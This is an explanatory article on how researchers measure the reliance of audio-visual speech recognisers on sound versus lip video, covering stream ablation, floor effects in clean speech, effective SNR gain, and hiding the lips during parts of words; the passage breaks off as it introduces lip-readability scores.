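# Measuring how much audio-visual speech recognition relies on sound and on lip movements

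## How audio-visual speech recognisers work and what reliance can mean

Audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) automatically transcribes speech from the sound of the voice and video of the speaker's lips. Background noise corrupts the sound but not the picture, so the video helps most where ordinary speech recognition fails, such as in a crowded restaurant or when a second person is talking nearby. In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) report an average error rate in noise of 25.8% for an audio-only recogniser and 5.8% for one that also had the video.

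A result like that shows that video is useful, but not how much a particular recogniser depends on each of the two streams (audio and video, which most papers call "modalities"). Researchers have devised several reliance scores, numbers meant to express how much a model depends on one stream, but the scores do not all measure the same thing. This is partly because "reliance" covers at least three different questions, and partly because recognisers combine audio and video at quite different points.

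### From recording to transcript

A four-second clip of someone giving a talk, for example, contains 64,000 sound samples (16,000 per second) and 100 video frames (25 per second). Software finds the mouth in each frame and crops a 96-by-96-pixel square around it, so the recogniser receives no images of the speaker's hands or slides.

Each stream then goes through an encoder, a neural network that turns raw input into a sequence of feature vectors (lists of numbers that describe the signal). The audio encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, produces 50 vectors per second, or 200 for this clip. AV-HuBERT, a common choice for the video, produces one per frame, or 100. Each vector represents a moment in the clip, but most encoders mix information across time, so it also contains some information about the moments around it.

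The decoder writes the text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; the recogniser in *Auto-AVSR* (2023) has a vocabulary of 5,000 such pieces. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, given the audio features A, the video features V and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

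P(transcript) = p(y₁ | A, V) × p(y₂ | A, V, y₁) × p(y₃ | A, V, y₁, y₂) × …

In practice the software tracks several candidate transcripts in parallel, often 15, and returns the best one. The emitted token, the piece of text the model produced, may differ from the reference token, the piece at that place in the correct transcript. A wrong token also affects the rest of the transcript, because every later probability depends on it.

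### Errors, noise and test clips

The standard measure of quality is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If the speaker says "she put the bat on the shelf" and the model writes "she put the mat on shelf", there is one substitution and one deletion in seven words, a WER of 29%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. WER counts all errors equally, so writing "mat" for "bat" is as bad as writing "helicopter".

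Experimenters make the task harder by mixing noise into the sound at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In decibels, this is ten times the base-10 logarithm of speech power divided by noise power. At 0 dB the speech and noise have equal power, and at -10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. "Clean" means only that nobody added noise to the original recording. The added noise is usually babble, the sound of many people talking at once. For *Whisper-Flamingo*, Rouditchenko, Gong and colleagues (2024) made babble by mixing the voices of 30 speakers, while other groups take it from the noise collections NOISEX or MUSAN.

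Some types of noise make recognition much harder than others at the same SNR. In *Auto-AVSR*, the audio-only model's WER at -7.5 dB was 8.3% under babble, 56.8% under pink noise (a hiss weighted towards low frequencies) and 88.9% under white noise. The model was trained on that same babble but not on pink or white noise. SNR figures are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same type of noise, and preferably the same training recipe.

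Nearly all the work uses two English collections. LRS2 has about 225 hours of BBC television, and its test set of 1,243 clips lasts half an hour. LRS3 has somewhat over 400 hours of TED and TEDx talks. *LRS3-TED* (Afouras, Chung and Zisserman, 2018) lists 1,452 test clips, but later papers use 1,321, about 0.9 hours. Its makers limited test sentences to 100 characters or six seconds. They also ran an automatic check that the lips matched the sound and discarded clips where no visible face did, so sound and lips agree in practically every test clip.

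The LRS3 test set is now nearly solved in clean conditions. Cheng, Tan and Zhu (2026), in *DoubleHelix*, reach a WER of 0.68% on clean speech and 11.6% under babble at -5 dB. The set has roughly 10,000 words, so the audio-only Auto-AVSR (1.0%) and the audio-visual one (0.9%) differ by only about ten words. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, assembled new clips that match LRS3 in length, noise, head pose, speech rate and speaker demographics. Five leading models with WERs of 1.5% or lower on the original set had WERs between 14.0% and 23.5% on the new clips.

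### Where the streams meet

Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, compared six recognisers that between them cover the main ways of combining sound and lips.

Auto-AVSR has the simplest design. Audio and video each have a full, separate encoder, and each encoder outputs 25 vectors per second. At every time step, the system concatenates the audio and video vectors and passes the result through a small two-layer network, which outputs a single vector of 768 numbers. The decoder receives only this combined vector, so it cannot draw on one stream alone.

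AV-HuBERT joins the streams earlier. Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, gave it small encoders, with just a single linear layer for the sound, so most of the processing happens in a transformer that handles both streams together. A transformer is a network in which each position can draw on every other position, with weights that depend on the content, so the sound at one moment can alter how the model processes the lips at another. The designers deliberately kept the audio encoder simple because models learn to get from sound to words more easily than from lips to words, and they wanted to keep the sound from dominating. For the same reason, they blanked one whole stream at random during pre-training.

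Whisper-Flamingo keeps the streams apart until the decoder. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of speech, and its decoder already has cross-attention to the audio, a mechanism that retrieves the relevant audio features for each new token. Rouditchenko and colleagues inserted further layers with cross-attention to the video. Leaving out a normalisation step, the heart of such a layer is

x′ = x + tanh(α) × Attention(x, v)

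where x is the decoder's internal state, v the video features and α a number that the model learns. Training starts with α at zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the system begins as ordinary Whisper and gradually learns how much video to admit. Without the new layers, the audio-only model is back unchanged.

The same kind of lip features can help or hurt recognition depending on where they are combined with the audio. Rouditchenko and colleagues tested this with a medium-sized Whisper under babble at 0 dB, where audio alone gave a WER of 12.6%. Adding the video features before Whisper's encoder lowered the WER to 10.0%, merging them after the encoder raised it to 16.5%, and using the gated layers lowered it to 7.0%. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the meeting point, because Whisper's own weights were frozen in the gated version but retrained in the other two. A model can also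 have more than one meeting point. *Noise-Robust AV-ASR Using Visual Features Both in the Whisper Encoder and Decoder* (2026) describes a system that adds the video to the audio features in the encoder and also feeds it to the decoder through gated layers.

The remaining three recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. *Large Language Models are Strong Audio-Visual Speech Recognition Learners* (Cappellazzo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes Llama-AVSR, in which small networks called projectors convert the features of each stream into vectors of the kind the language model uses for text. The system shortens the audio by a factor of four and the video by a factor of two, so the four-second clip becomes 50 audio tokens and 50 video tokens. These go into the language model's input beside a written instruction to transcribe "speech and video", and the model's attention can then draw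 on either kind of token as it would on words. On clean LRS3 the best version scores 0.77% with video and 0.79% without it, a difference of perhaps two words.

Llama-SMoP replaces the projector with a pool of small expert networks and a router that picks two of them for each token (Cappellazzo, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling and Enhancing LLM-based AVSR*). The variant in the six-model comparison uses one router and one pool for both sound and lips, so some mixing of the two streams can happen before the language model. A variant with separate routers and experts for each stream had a lower error rate at every model size tested.

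*Omni-AVSR* (Cappellazzo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one set of weights on audio-only, video-only and audio-visual recognition, leaving out the tokens of the absent stream. One version scores 1.2%, 26.8% and 1.0% on the three tasks on LRS3. Its training therefore includes inputs without sound, unlike that of a recogniser always trained with both streams.

Newer designs mix the audio and video streams further. DoubleHelix uses each stream's features to adjust the other's in three rounds before passing both to the language model. By then, the vectors still called audio features contain a good deal of information about lip movements.

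### Why lips carry less than sound

The lips close and open in almost the same way for "pat", "bat" and "mat", because the differences between /p/, /b/ and /m/ are produced out of sight. The vocal folds start to vibrate earlier for /b/ than for /p/, and for /m/ air escapes through the nose. Sounds that can't be told apart from a single video frame are called homophemes, and Shi and colleagues give 'p' and 'b', 'f' and 'v', and 'sh' and 'ch' as examples. Other consonants, like /k/ and /g/, are formed at the back of the mouth and are barely visible. Some of the cues that distinguish consonants are also shorter than a video frame, which lasts 40 milliseconds.

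*Auto-AVSR* reports a WER on clean LRS3 of 1.0% for a model trained on sound and 19.1% for a separate model trained on lip movements. The same lip-reading design had a WER of 33.0% on the same test set when trained on 818 hours of material instead of 3,448, so the 19.1% depends partly on the amount of training data and doesn't measure how much information the lips contain.

Four words in five is still a surprisingly good result for a signal that cannot separate "bat" from "mat". The decoder's knowledge of language, a third source of information for the transcript, explains much of it. Each probability depends on the words so far, so after "she put the" a noun is likely and "of" is not, regardless of the sound or video. The Auto-AVSR team added a language model trained on 166 million characters of text to its lip-reading models, but left it out of the models with sound because it did not improve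 them. This fits the idea that language knowledge matters more when the evidence from the input is weaker.

Context also affects audio-visual recognition. When Lin and colleagues let clips run up to 20 seconds, Whisper-Flamingo's WER on their new material fell from 18.6% to 9.9%, which they attributed to the extra linguistic context. Llama-AVSR got slightly worse, but only because it stops after 32 tokens. A score that divides all the credit between audio and video cannot show the contribution of context.

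### Three meanings of reliance

Suppose a speaker says "she put the bat on the shelf" and a burst of babble covers the start of "bat". The vowel and the final /t/ are still audible, and the video shows closed lips just before the vowel.

The sound fits "bat", "hat", "cat", "mat" and a few other words, and the lip movements show that the first consonant is /p/, /b/ or /m/. Together they leave "bat", "mat" and "pat", and knowledge of English makes "pat" improbable after "put the". Neither the recording nor the context distinguishes "bat" from "mat". The information available about the word depends on the recording and on English, so it is the same for any recogniser.

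A stream's influence is how much it changes the model's output, which can differ from how much information it carries. If a recogniser writes "hat" from the sound alone and "mat" once it has the video, the video has had a large influence. Another recogniser might write "hat" both times, even though the lips carried information that could have changed the word. In *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Lin and Harte (2024) found only a hint of this in Auto-AVSR. Its lip-reading version made slightly fewer errors on words that people can guess from silent video, but this weak correlation disappeared when the model also had the sound.

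Reliance can also mean how much the video helps the recogniser reach the correct word, here "bat". When the video changed the output from "hat" to "mat", it did not reduce the error count, since both words are wrong. It may well have raised the probability of "bat" too, so a finer measure than WER could show some progress. If the noise is a little weaker and the sound leaves "hat" barely ahead of "bat", even a slight influence from the video is enough to correct the error. If the sound already favours "bat", video that shifts the output towards "mat" does harm, however strong its influence.

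Error rates measure how much sound and lip movements each help a model recognise speech. Shapley values measure how much each influences the model's output, using a method from game theory that divides the output probability among the inputs. Cappellazzo and colleagues call Shapley values performance-agnostic because the calculation does not depend on whether the output is correct.

Even for one of these questions, the contributions of sound and lips may not be separable. Shi and colleagues point out that when two people talk at once, an audio-only recogniser cannot determine whose words to transcribe, and that video helps it identify the right speaker. The recogniser may then get the words almost entirely from the sound, but use the lips to determine which voice to transcribe. Removing either stream would make the transcript fail, so the percentage credited to each depends on the rule used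 to divide the credit.

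## Comparing error rates with one stream removed

The most direct way to measure reliance is ablation, or removing one stream and counting how many more errors the recogniser makes. Researchers run the same test clips with both streams, without video and without sound, and calculate a word error rate (WER) for each run. The benefit of video is the audio-only WER minus the WER with both streams. If a recogniser's WER is 12% from sound alone, 40% from video alone and 7% from both, adding video lowers the WER by 5 percentage points and adding sound lowers it by 33. These two benefits are not shares of a total, and either can be negative, since some recognisers make fewer errors without one of their streams.

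How to remove a stream depends on the model's design. Hsu and Shi (2022) replaced the missing stream's feature vectors with zeros in *u-HuBERT*, the successor to AV-HuBERT. Llama-AVSR can run without the audio or video tokens in its language model's input, and Whisper-Flamingo can run without the layers that bring in the video. Everything else, including the noise and the decoder settings, has to stay the same in all three runs.

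Ablation can entirely miss a stream's influence on the output. If adding video corrects 50 words in a test set and makes 50 others wrong, the WER stays the same even though 100 words changed.

### One model or several

Researchers use the label "audio-only" for two different experiments. In one, they blank the video input of a trained audio-visual model to test how that model performs without it. In the other, they train one model on sound and a second on sound and video, then compare the two to test whether video was worth adding. The separate audio-only model learned to recognize speech without video, so its WER does not show how the audio-visual model uses lip movements.

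The two experiments can give quite different results for the same recogniser. Makino, Liao and colleagues (2019) ran both at Google for *Recurrent Neural Network Transducer for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, with 31,000 hours of YouTube video for training and 25 hours for testing. They also trained a version with the sound removed from a random 30% of its training clips.

| WER (%) | Both streams | Audio only | Video only |
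|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 20.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| One model, stream blanked | 20.5 | 24.0 | 98.8 |
| One model, sound missing from 30% of training clips | 19.8 | 46.0 | 50.3 |

The first two rows use the same audio-visual model. Video lowers the error rate by 1.0 point in the first comparison and by 3.5 points in the second. The second figure is larger because the audio-visual model recognizes speech from sound alone less accurately than a model built for that task.

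In the third row, the apparent benefit of video rises to 26.2 points, while the WER with both streams hardly changes (the 95% confidence intervals, about half a point either way, overlap). The model learned to read lips nearly as well as the dedicated lip reader. But a dedicated audio model gets a WER of 21.5% from the same sound, so more than half of the errors behind this model's 46.0% WER without video come from poor handling of sound when video is missing.

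Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023) proposed in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* that losing some or all of the video should not make an audio-visual model worse than an audio-only one. Checking this requires both experiments. The Google model does not meet the standard, with an error rate of 24.0% against 21.5% for the audio-only model.

### Six recognisers without sound or without video

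In March 2026 Cappellazzo and colleagues published a test of the six recognisers compared in *Dr. SHAP-AV*. They used the single-model design in clean conditions, removing all the audio or all the video features from each trained model. Every model's WER stayed close to its score with both streams when the video was removed, but most models' WER rose to roughly 10 to 100 times that score when the audio was removed.

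The four models trained only on the combined task (Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP, Whisper-Flamingo and Auto-AVSR) failed almost completely without sound. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, whose training also included lip reading, performed better. Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that recognition in clean conditions relies largely on sound alone, and that explicit lip-reading training is a key factor in getting models to extract useful information from the video.

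The first conclusion is reasonable, but "orders of magnitude" makes the contrast sound more informative than it is. Omni-AVSR's error rate from video alone is 26.8%, which is 27 times its 1.0% with both streams but still good for lip reading. In Cappellazzo and colleagues' tests for Omni-AVSR, a version of Llama-AVSR trained only on lip reading scored 27.4% at the same video compression. When a model's error rate with both streams is 1%, even competent lip reading will have an error rate more than ten times higher.

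The near-total failures need a different explanation, and missing information in the video features is unlikely to be it. Cappellazzo and colleagues also trained lip-reading versions of Llama-AVSR with the same AV-HuBERT video encoder. With the encoder frozen, as it is in the audio-visual version, the WER was 29.2% with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters and 26.9% with one of 8 billion, so the features were sufficient to get roughly seven words in ten right. The audio-visual version had never had to produce a transcript from those features alone.

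### Failure on an unfamiliar input

A model trained only on paired audio and video has never received input without sound. In Auto-AVSR, for instance, replacing the audio vectors with zeros may produce combined vectors unlike any the decoder received in training. The transcript can then be nonsense even if lip movements considerably affected the output when sound was present. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase in errors comes from the model's reliance on sound and how much from the unfamiliar input.

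Hsu and Shi's results show how large the second effect can be. They pre-trained their models on 1,759 hours of video and fine-tuned them on 433 hours with both streams. The four versions below differ only in whether training sometimes dropped a whole stream.

| Whole streams dropped during | Both (%) | Audio only (%) | Video only (%) | Both, 0 dB babble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither stage | 1.3 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 4.8 |
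| pre-training | 1.2 | 1.7 | 32.4 | 5.2 |
| fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| both stages | 1.3 | 1.5 | 29.1 | 4.6 |

On clean speech with both streams, the four models have nearly equal error rates. But removing video raises the error rate by 20.1 points for the first model and by 0.5 points or less for the others. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the first model depends on video far more than the others do.

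Hsu and Shi draw the opposite conclusion from the noisy column. Dropping streams during fine-tuning lowered the WER in babble noise from 4.8% to 4.1% and from 5.2% to 4.6%. They think this is because occasionally losing the sound encourages a model to rely more on the video. If they are right, the model with the highest ablation score for video is not the one that relies on video most.

Dropping a stream during pre-training can be enough to prepare a model for a missing stream. Hsu and Shi fine-tuned two more models on labelled sound only, so neither was trained directly to turn video into text. The model whose pre-training had sometimes dropped a stream had an error rate of 31.6% on video alone, against 96.8% for the other. Both were fine-tuned on the same labelled speech, but they differed in whether they had learned during pre-training to represent sound and lip movements in similar ways.

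But training with missing streams doesn't always solve the problem. Makino and colleagues trained another version with the sound removed from 30% of clips and the video from 10%, and its audio-only WER was still 45.6%. Dropping streams during training can also change the model that researchers want to measure. According to *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024), Mandarin recognisers trained with more video dropout (blanked video frames) behave more like audio-only ones.

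A small change in error rate after removing a stream is better evidence than a large increase, because the unfamiliar input can itself cause errors. If a model transcribes just as well without the video, it did not need the video for those clips. It may still have used the video when it was available, because either stream can be enough when both carry the same information.

Someone deciding whether to install a recogniser where the camera or microphone may fail needs to know how sharply accuracy drops when either stream is lost. But that drop is a weak measure of how the model works when it has both streams.

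### The floor in clean speech

In clean speech, audio-only models often make so few errors that video can barely improve on them. The fine-tuned audio-only Whisper behind Whisper-Flamingo has a WER of 0.85% on LRS3, or about 85 errors, so even if video corrected every error, the WER would fall by only 0.85 points. This is a floor effect, where scores are so close to the lowest possible value that a real benefit can't show up in them.

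Noise makes room for it. Rouditchenko and colleagues tested their largest recogniser in both conditions and obtained the following WERs:

| Condition | Audio only (%) | Both streams (%) | Benefit of video (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.86 | -0.01 |
| Babble, 0 dB | 11.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Both rows use the same weights. The added video layers nearly halve the error rate in babble, although they would seem useless from the clean result alone.

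Details unrelated to video can also outweigh differences this small. When Rouditchenko and colleagues had the decoder track 15 candidate transcripts instead of one, the clean WER rose to 2.0% both with and without video, a change more than a hundred times the difference that video made. If the audio-only model used one setting and the audio-visual model used the other, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of the decoder setting.

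The amount of training data matters for the same reason. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that video lowered Llama-AVSR's clean WER from 1.1% to 0.95% with 433 hours of training data, but only from 0.79% to 0.77% with 1,756 hours. They observe that video helps less with more training data. This is true of the clean scores, but a model that starts at 0.79% has little room to improve. In babble noise at 0 dB, the 433-hour versions had a WER of 12.3% without video and 4.2% with it.

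Expressing the benefit as a percentage of the audio-only WER does not remove the floor effect. A drop from 2.0% to 1.5% is a 25% relative improvement, but it amounts to only about 50 words on LRS3.

The floor also limits what the six-model test can show. Any recogniser that is accurate enough from audio alone would lose little when video is removed from clean speech, whether or not it can use lip movements well in noise. The result therefore supports a claim about the models only on clean speech.

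Noisy sound can make an audio-visual model less accurate than lip reading alone, depending on how the model was trained. Google's lip-reading model had a WER of 48.5% regardless of the noise. Makino and colleagues measured a WER of 57.4% for the separately trained audio-visual model in babble at 0 dB. After they retrained it with overlapping speech mixed into a tenth of the training clips, its WER in the same babble fell to 42.3%.

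### A harder test set without added noise

A harder test set, like added noise, can raise error rates that are too close to zero to compare. In June 2026 Lin and colleagues published MV2LRS3, the matched test set on which five leading recognisers had WERs of 14.0% or more. They took the clips from the English validation part of MultiVSR, a collection of nearly 12,000 hours of YouTube video made for lip reading. MultiVSR came without sound, so they downloaded the audio from the original videos. They then cut the clips at punctuation marks, including commas, to get short utterances.

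To match LRS3, Lin and colleagues described every clip with eight numbers, including its duration, its speech rate, the speaker's apparent age, gender and skin tone, the average turn of the head to the side, and how much that turn varied over the clip. They gave some numbers more weight in the matching, for example 100 each for duration, age and average head turn but 40 for speech rate. They adjusted the weights until plots of each characteristic looked alike for the two sets.

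For each LRS3 test clip, they found the five most similar new clips and picked one at random. They repeated the draw five times and averaged the results. A set ten times larger, matched slightly less closely, gave somewhat lower WERs and the same ranking of the models.

The next comparison covers performance with both streams, with sound alone and with video alone. AV-HuBERT and USR, a recogniser that uses one set of weights for all three tasks, were each tested as a single model. The other three rows show comparisons between separately trained models.

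| Model | Design | Both (%) | Audio only (%) | Video only (%) | Benefit of video (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-HuBERT | one model | 23.5 | 23.6 | 65.1 | 0.1 |
| USR | one model | 21.5 | 21.0 | 57.9 | -0.5 |
| Auto-AVSR | separate models | 14.0 | 16.4 | 45.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-AVSR | separate models | 16.5 | 15.3 | 81.5 | -1.2 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | separate models | 18.6 | 16.6 | not given | -2.0 |

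In Lin and colleagues' results, three of the five models do better on audio alone. Auto-AVSR does clearly worse without video, and AV-HuBERT's scores are nearly tied, with audio-visual input ahead by a tenth of a point. These results support the phrase "most models" in the paper's introduction, but not "almost all" in its discussion.

Even three out of five is a little generous, because USR's gap is only half a point. Its WER with both streams had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across the five draws, and Lin and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the audio-only scores. Since both runs can use the same clips, comparing them clip by clip would be a better test of whether the gap is real than comparing two averages.

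The claim that video "actively degrades" accuracy is best supported for Whisper-Flamingo. Although its audio-only and audio-visual versions count as separate models, the audio-only version is the same frozen Whisper without the added video layers. The two extra points of error in the audio-visual version must therefore come from those layers and what they pass on from the video.

Llama-AVSR's 1.2-point difference is harder to interpret. Its audio-only version merges every three audio vectors into one token, while the audio-visual version merges four, so the two receive the sound at different resolutions. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that merging up to five did no harm on LRS3, but it might on less familiar clips. Because the two versions are separate models, comparing them cannot show whether the video stream was harmful or the audio stream was less suitable.

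The reference transcripts may also favour audio-only recognisers. They come from a version of Whisper, which works from sound alone, and a manual check of one hour of material found a WER of 2.3%. An audio-only recogniser built on Whisper may repeat some of the same mistakes and be scored as correct, whereas an audio-visual one that used the video to find the right word would be marked wrong. Llama-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo are both built on Whisper, and their gaps of 1.2 and 2.0 points are smaller than the references' error rate. Repeated mistakes could account for part of each gap but not all of it, since few recognisers would repeat every one.

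Auto-AVSR, the one model that clearly gained from video, was trained partly on AVSpeech, which is drawn from the same YouTube videos as MultiVSR. Lin and colleagues warn that this overlap may explain why Auto-AVSR ranked first. It could equally explain why video helped, if the lip-reading part of the model had already learned from some of the speakers in MultiVSR.

Audio-only WERs were between 15.3% and 23.6%, which left plenty of room for improvement, so the floor effect cannot explain why video helped so little here. Lip movements may not help with the kinds of errors the models made. The new clips are no noisier than LRS3, and many errors were not misheard consonants. For AV-HuBERT, USR and Whisper-Flamingo, more than half of the errors were insertions, words the speaker never said. The models also did worse on words that don't occur in the LRS3 test set, by 3.0 to 11.4 points.

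Lin and colleagues doubt that models which gain nothing from video in these conditions are equipped for noisy rooms with several speakers. However, a model that gains nothing from video when the audio is clean may still benefit from it in noise. Whisper-Flamingo gains nothing from video on clean LRS3 but makes about half as many errors with it in babble at 0 dB. A test without added noise cannot show whether video would help it as much in babble on the new clips.

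## Measuring the benefit of video in decibels and by word

A benefit in WER points is hard to interpret without the noise level. Effective SNR gain expresses the benefit in decibels, as how much more noise a model can handle at the same WER when it also has the video. Neither measure shows which words the video helped with or which lip movements mattered. To find out, researchers hide the lips during part of each word, or check whether a model makes fewer errors on words that people can easily lip-read.

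### Effective SNR gain

Potamianos, Neti and colleagues (2001), in *Large-vocabulary audio-visual speech recognition by machines and humans*, used effective SNR gain to compare a recogniser with human listeners. The calculation starts with the audio-only WER at a chosen reference SNR, s₀. The experimenter then measures the WER with both streams at several noise levels and finds the SNR, s*, at which it equals that audio-only WER:

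gain = s₀ − s*, where WER with both streams at s* = audio-only WER at s₀

Suppose a recogniser has an audio-only WER of 12% at 0 dB. With video, its WER is 10% at -2.5 dB and 16% at -5 dB. On a straight line between these two points, the WER reaches 12% a third of the way along, at about -3.3 dB, so the gain is about 3.3 dB. Video therefore lets the recogniser keep the same WER at slightly more than twice the noise power.

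Potamianos and colleagues used a reference of 10 dB. Recognisers now generally perform well at that level, which leaves little for video to improve. In December 2024 Lin and Harte therefore proposed 0 dB as the reference.

They calculated the gain in pink noise for Auto-AVSR and two other recognisers published in 2023. AV-RelScore shares much of Auto-AVSR's design but adds a module that weighs each stream by its reliability. The Audio-Visual Efficient Conformer (AVEC) has additional training objectives inside its encoders, partly to stop the model from ignoring the video.

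| Model | WER with both streams, LRS2 at 0 dB (%) | Gain on LRS2 (dB) | Gain on LRS3 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| AV-RelScore | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| AVEC | 15.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

Lin and Harte claim that a low WER does not guarantee a high gain. AVEC's results support this, since it has the highest WER in noise and the largest gain on both test sets. There is less support for their stronger claim that the model with the best WER has the lowest gain. This holds only on LRS2, since AV-RelScore has the lowest gain on LRS3. Even on LRS2, the two models' gains differ by just 0.3 dB, and Lin and Harte give no confidence intervals.

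### What else affects the gain

Differences in training may partly explain why AVEC gains more from video than Auto-AVSR, which Lin and Harte attribute to AVEC making better use of the video. Auto-AVSR was trained on 3,448 hours of material and AVEC on 818. A model that has learned to recognise noisy speech well from sound alone makes fewer errors that the video could correct. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything, because AV-RelScore, which has separate models trained on LRS2 and LRS3, still gains slightly less on LRS3 than Auto-AVSR.

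The gain in decibels also depends on the slope of the error curve. Two recognisers could both have a WER of 12% from sound alone and 8% with video at 0 dB. If the first one's audio-visual WER rises by 1 point for every decibel of extra noise, it reaches 12% at -4 dB, a gain of 4 dB. If the second one's rises by 2 points per decibel, its gain is only 2 dB, although video removed the same number of errors at 0 dB. Part of this difference may be a real benefit of video, which can slow the rise in errors as the sound gets worse. But the slope also depends on the type of noise and on whether the model was trained on it.

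The reference level can change the result even for a single model. In *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Kim, Yang and Chang (2026) used a mixture of noise, speech and music to test three recognisers built on large language models, each with and without video. They published only WERs, but linear interpolation between their LRS3 results gives the gain in decibels.

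| Model | Audio-only WER at 0 dB (%) | WER with both at 0 dB (%) | Gain, 0 dB reference | Gain, -5 dB reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 6.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 dB | 5.8 dB |
| Omni-AVSR | 9.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 dB | 9.1 dB |
| Qwen-AVSR | 10.3 | 6.0 | 2.8 dB | 9.9 dB |

Moving the reference by 5 dB more than doubles every gain and puts Qwen-AVSR ahead of Omni-AVSR. The gain cannot be calculated with a reference of -10 dB, because the audio-only WERs at that level are between 76% and 80%, and no model's WER is that high with video, even at -15 dB, the noisiest condition. If a model can read lips with a WER below the reference value, its WER with video may never reach that value, however much noise is added.

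At -15 dB, Llama-AVSR has a WER of 104% with sound alone and 37% with sound and video. It can evidently get many words from the lips when it has even poor sound, so its near-total failure without sound was probably due more to unfamiliar input than to an inability to use video.

Hearing researchers avoid some of the problems with the reference level by fixing the score instead of the noise. They measure the speech-reception threshold, the SNR at which a listener reaches a set accuracy, with and without video, and take the difference as the benefit. Effective SNR gain fixes the noise level, so each recogniser has a different WER to match. Comparing how much noise each recogniser tolerates at the same WER, such as 10%, would be fairer.

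Lin and Harte recommended that researchers publish effective SNR gains alongside WERs. Researchers who test several noise levels already have most of the data needed to calculate these gains, but do not always do so. *MMS-LLaMA* (2025), for instance, gives WERs at -5 dB of 13.5% without video and 7.4% with it.

### The human benchmark of 6 dB

Potamianos and colleagues found that video gave both their recogniser and human transcribers a gain of about 6 dB, relative to audio-only performance at 10 dB. The gains differed considerably at other noise levels. Lin and Harte argue that human performance should set the target for machines, but none of their three recognisers gained as much as 6 dB at the 10 dB reference.

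The target is less precise than it looks, because the 2001 experiment used babble noise and IBM's ViaVoice recordings, while Lin and Harte used pink noise and clips from television and TED talks. Potamianos and Neti, in *Audio-Visual Speech Recognition in Challenging Environments*, describe the ViaVoice speakers as reading from a teleprompter in a quiet studio, with uniform lighting and their heads facing the camera, which are good conditions for lip reading. AVEC's 6.1 dB on LRS2 is not directly comparable with the human result either, because its reference is 0 dB.

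Potamianos and Neti also measured how much picture quality matters. They added babble to recordings of spoken digits until the audio-only WER was about 25% in each of three settings. Adding video then lowered the WER to 10.1% in the studio, 13.9% in offices and 14.4% in cars.

Older recognisers could gain more than 6 dB from video. In the lecture *Audio-Visual Automatic Speech Recognition*, Potamianos (2005) reported gains of 6, 7.5 and 10 dB for spoken digits in babble. The 6 dB gain came from merging the audio and video features, the 7.5 dB gain from combining the scores of separate audio and video models, and the 10 dB gain from also letting the two streams drift slightly out of step within a speech sound. The task, noise and audio-only baseline were the same for all three, so comparing them tells us much more about how well each system used the video than comparing Auto-AVSR with AVEC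 does.

The average human gain from video also depends partly on who takes part. Participants in *Development and Evaluation of Video Recordings for the OLSA Matrix Sentence Test* (2019) understood between 0 and 84% of the words from silent video, with an average of 50%. The better lip readers gained more decibels when video was added to the sound.

### Hiding the lips for part of a word

Lip movements often start before the sound they produce. Lin and Harte cite a recording of the word "drive" in which the mouth opens 400 milliseconds before the voice begins. People benefit most from video near the start of a word, so Lin and Harte expected recognisers to do worse when the lips were hidden at that point.

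To test this, Lin and Harte used alignment software to find the start and end of each word in the LRS2 test set. They painted over the lips in either the first or the middle third of the word's frames, leaving words shorter than three frames untouched. The audio contained pink noise at 0 dB.

| Model | Lips visible (WER, %) | First third hidden (%) | Middle third hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 3.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
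| AV-RelScore | 13.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| AVEC | 15.6 | 24.6 | 27.0 |

Only Auto-AVSR made more errors with the start of the word hidden, and only by 0.2 points. AVEC made more errors with the middle hidden. Lin and Harte interpret these results as a mismatch with human perception, but the test may not have hidden the early lip movements. The software locates the start of a word from the sound, so any lip movements before the sound fall in the frames of the previous word or pause. In "the bat", the lips may already be closing for the /b/ before the first hidden frame.

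The test gives clearer evidence that all three models depend on the video in noise. Auto-AVSR's WER rises by about 70% in both conditions, although AVEC's rises by far more in absolute terms, 9.0 to 11.4 points compared with Auto-AVSR's 2.4 to 2.6. Some of the extra errors could occur because the altered frames look like misleading lip movements. AV-RelScore should have been less vulnerable to this because its training included clips with covered lips, but its WER still rises by 65%. Comparing these results with the same models' audio-only WERs would show whether the altered video was worse than no video.

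### Words that are easy to read on the lips

Another approach is to look at the errors word by word. If a recogniser uses lip movements as people do, it should make fewer errors on words that people find easy to lip-read. Mouth and Facial Informativeness (MaFI) scores measure how easy each word is to lip-read. To produce them, 410 people watched silent clips of 2,276 English words and guessed the words. A word's score depends on how closely the guesses sound like it, so "pat" for "bat" counts as nearly right. Scores run from about -2.5 for the hardest words to 0 for the easiest.

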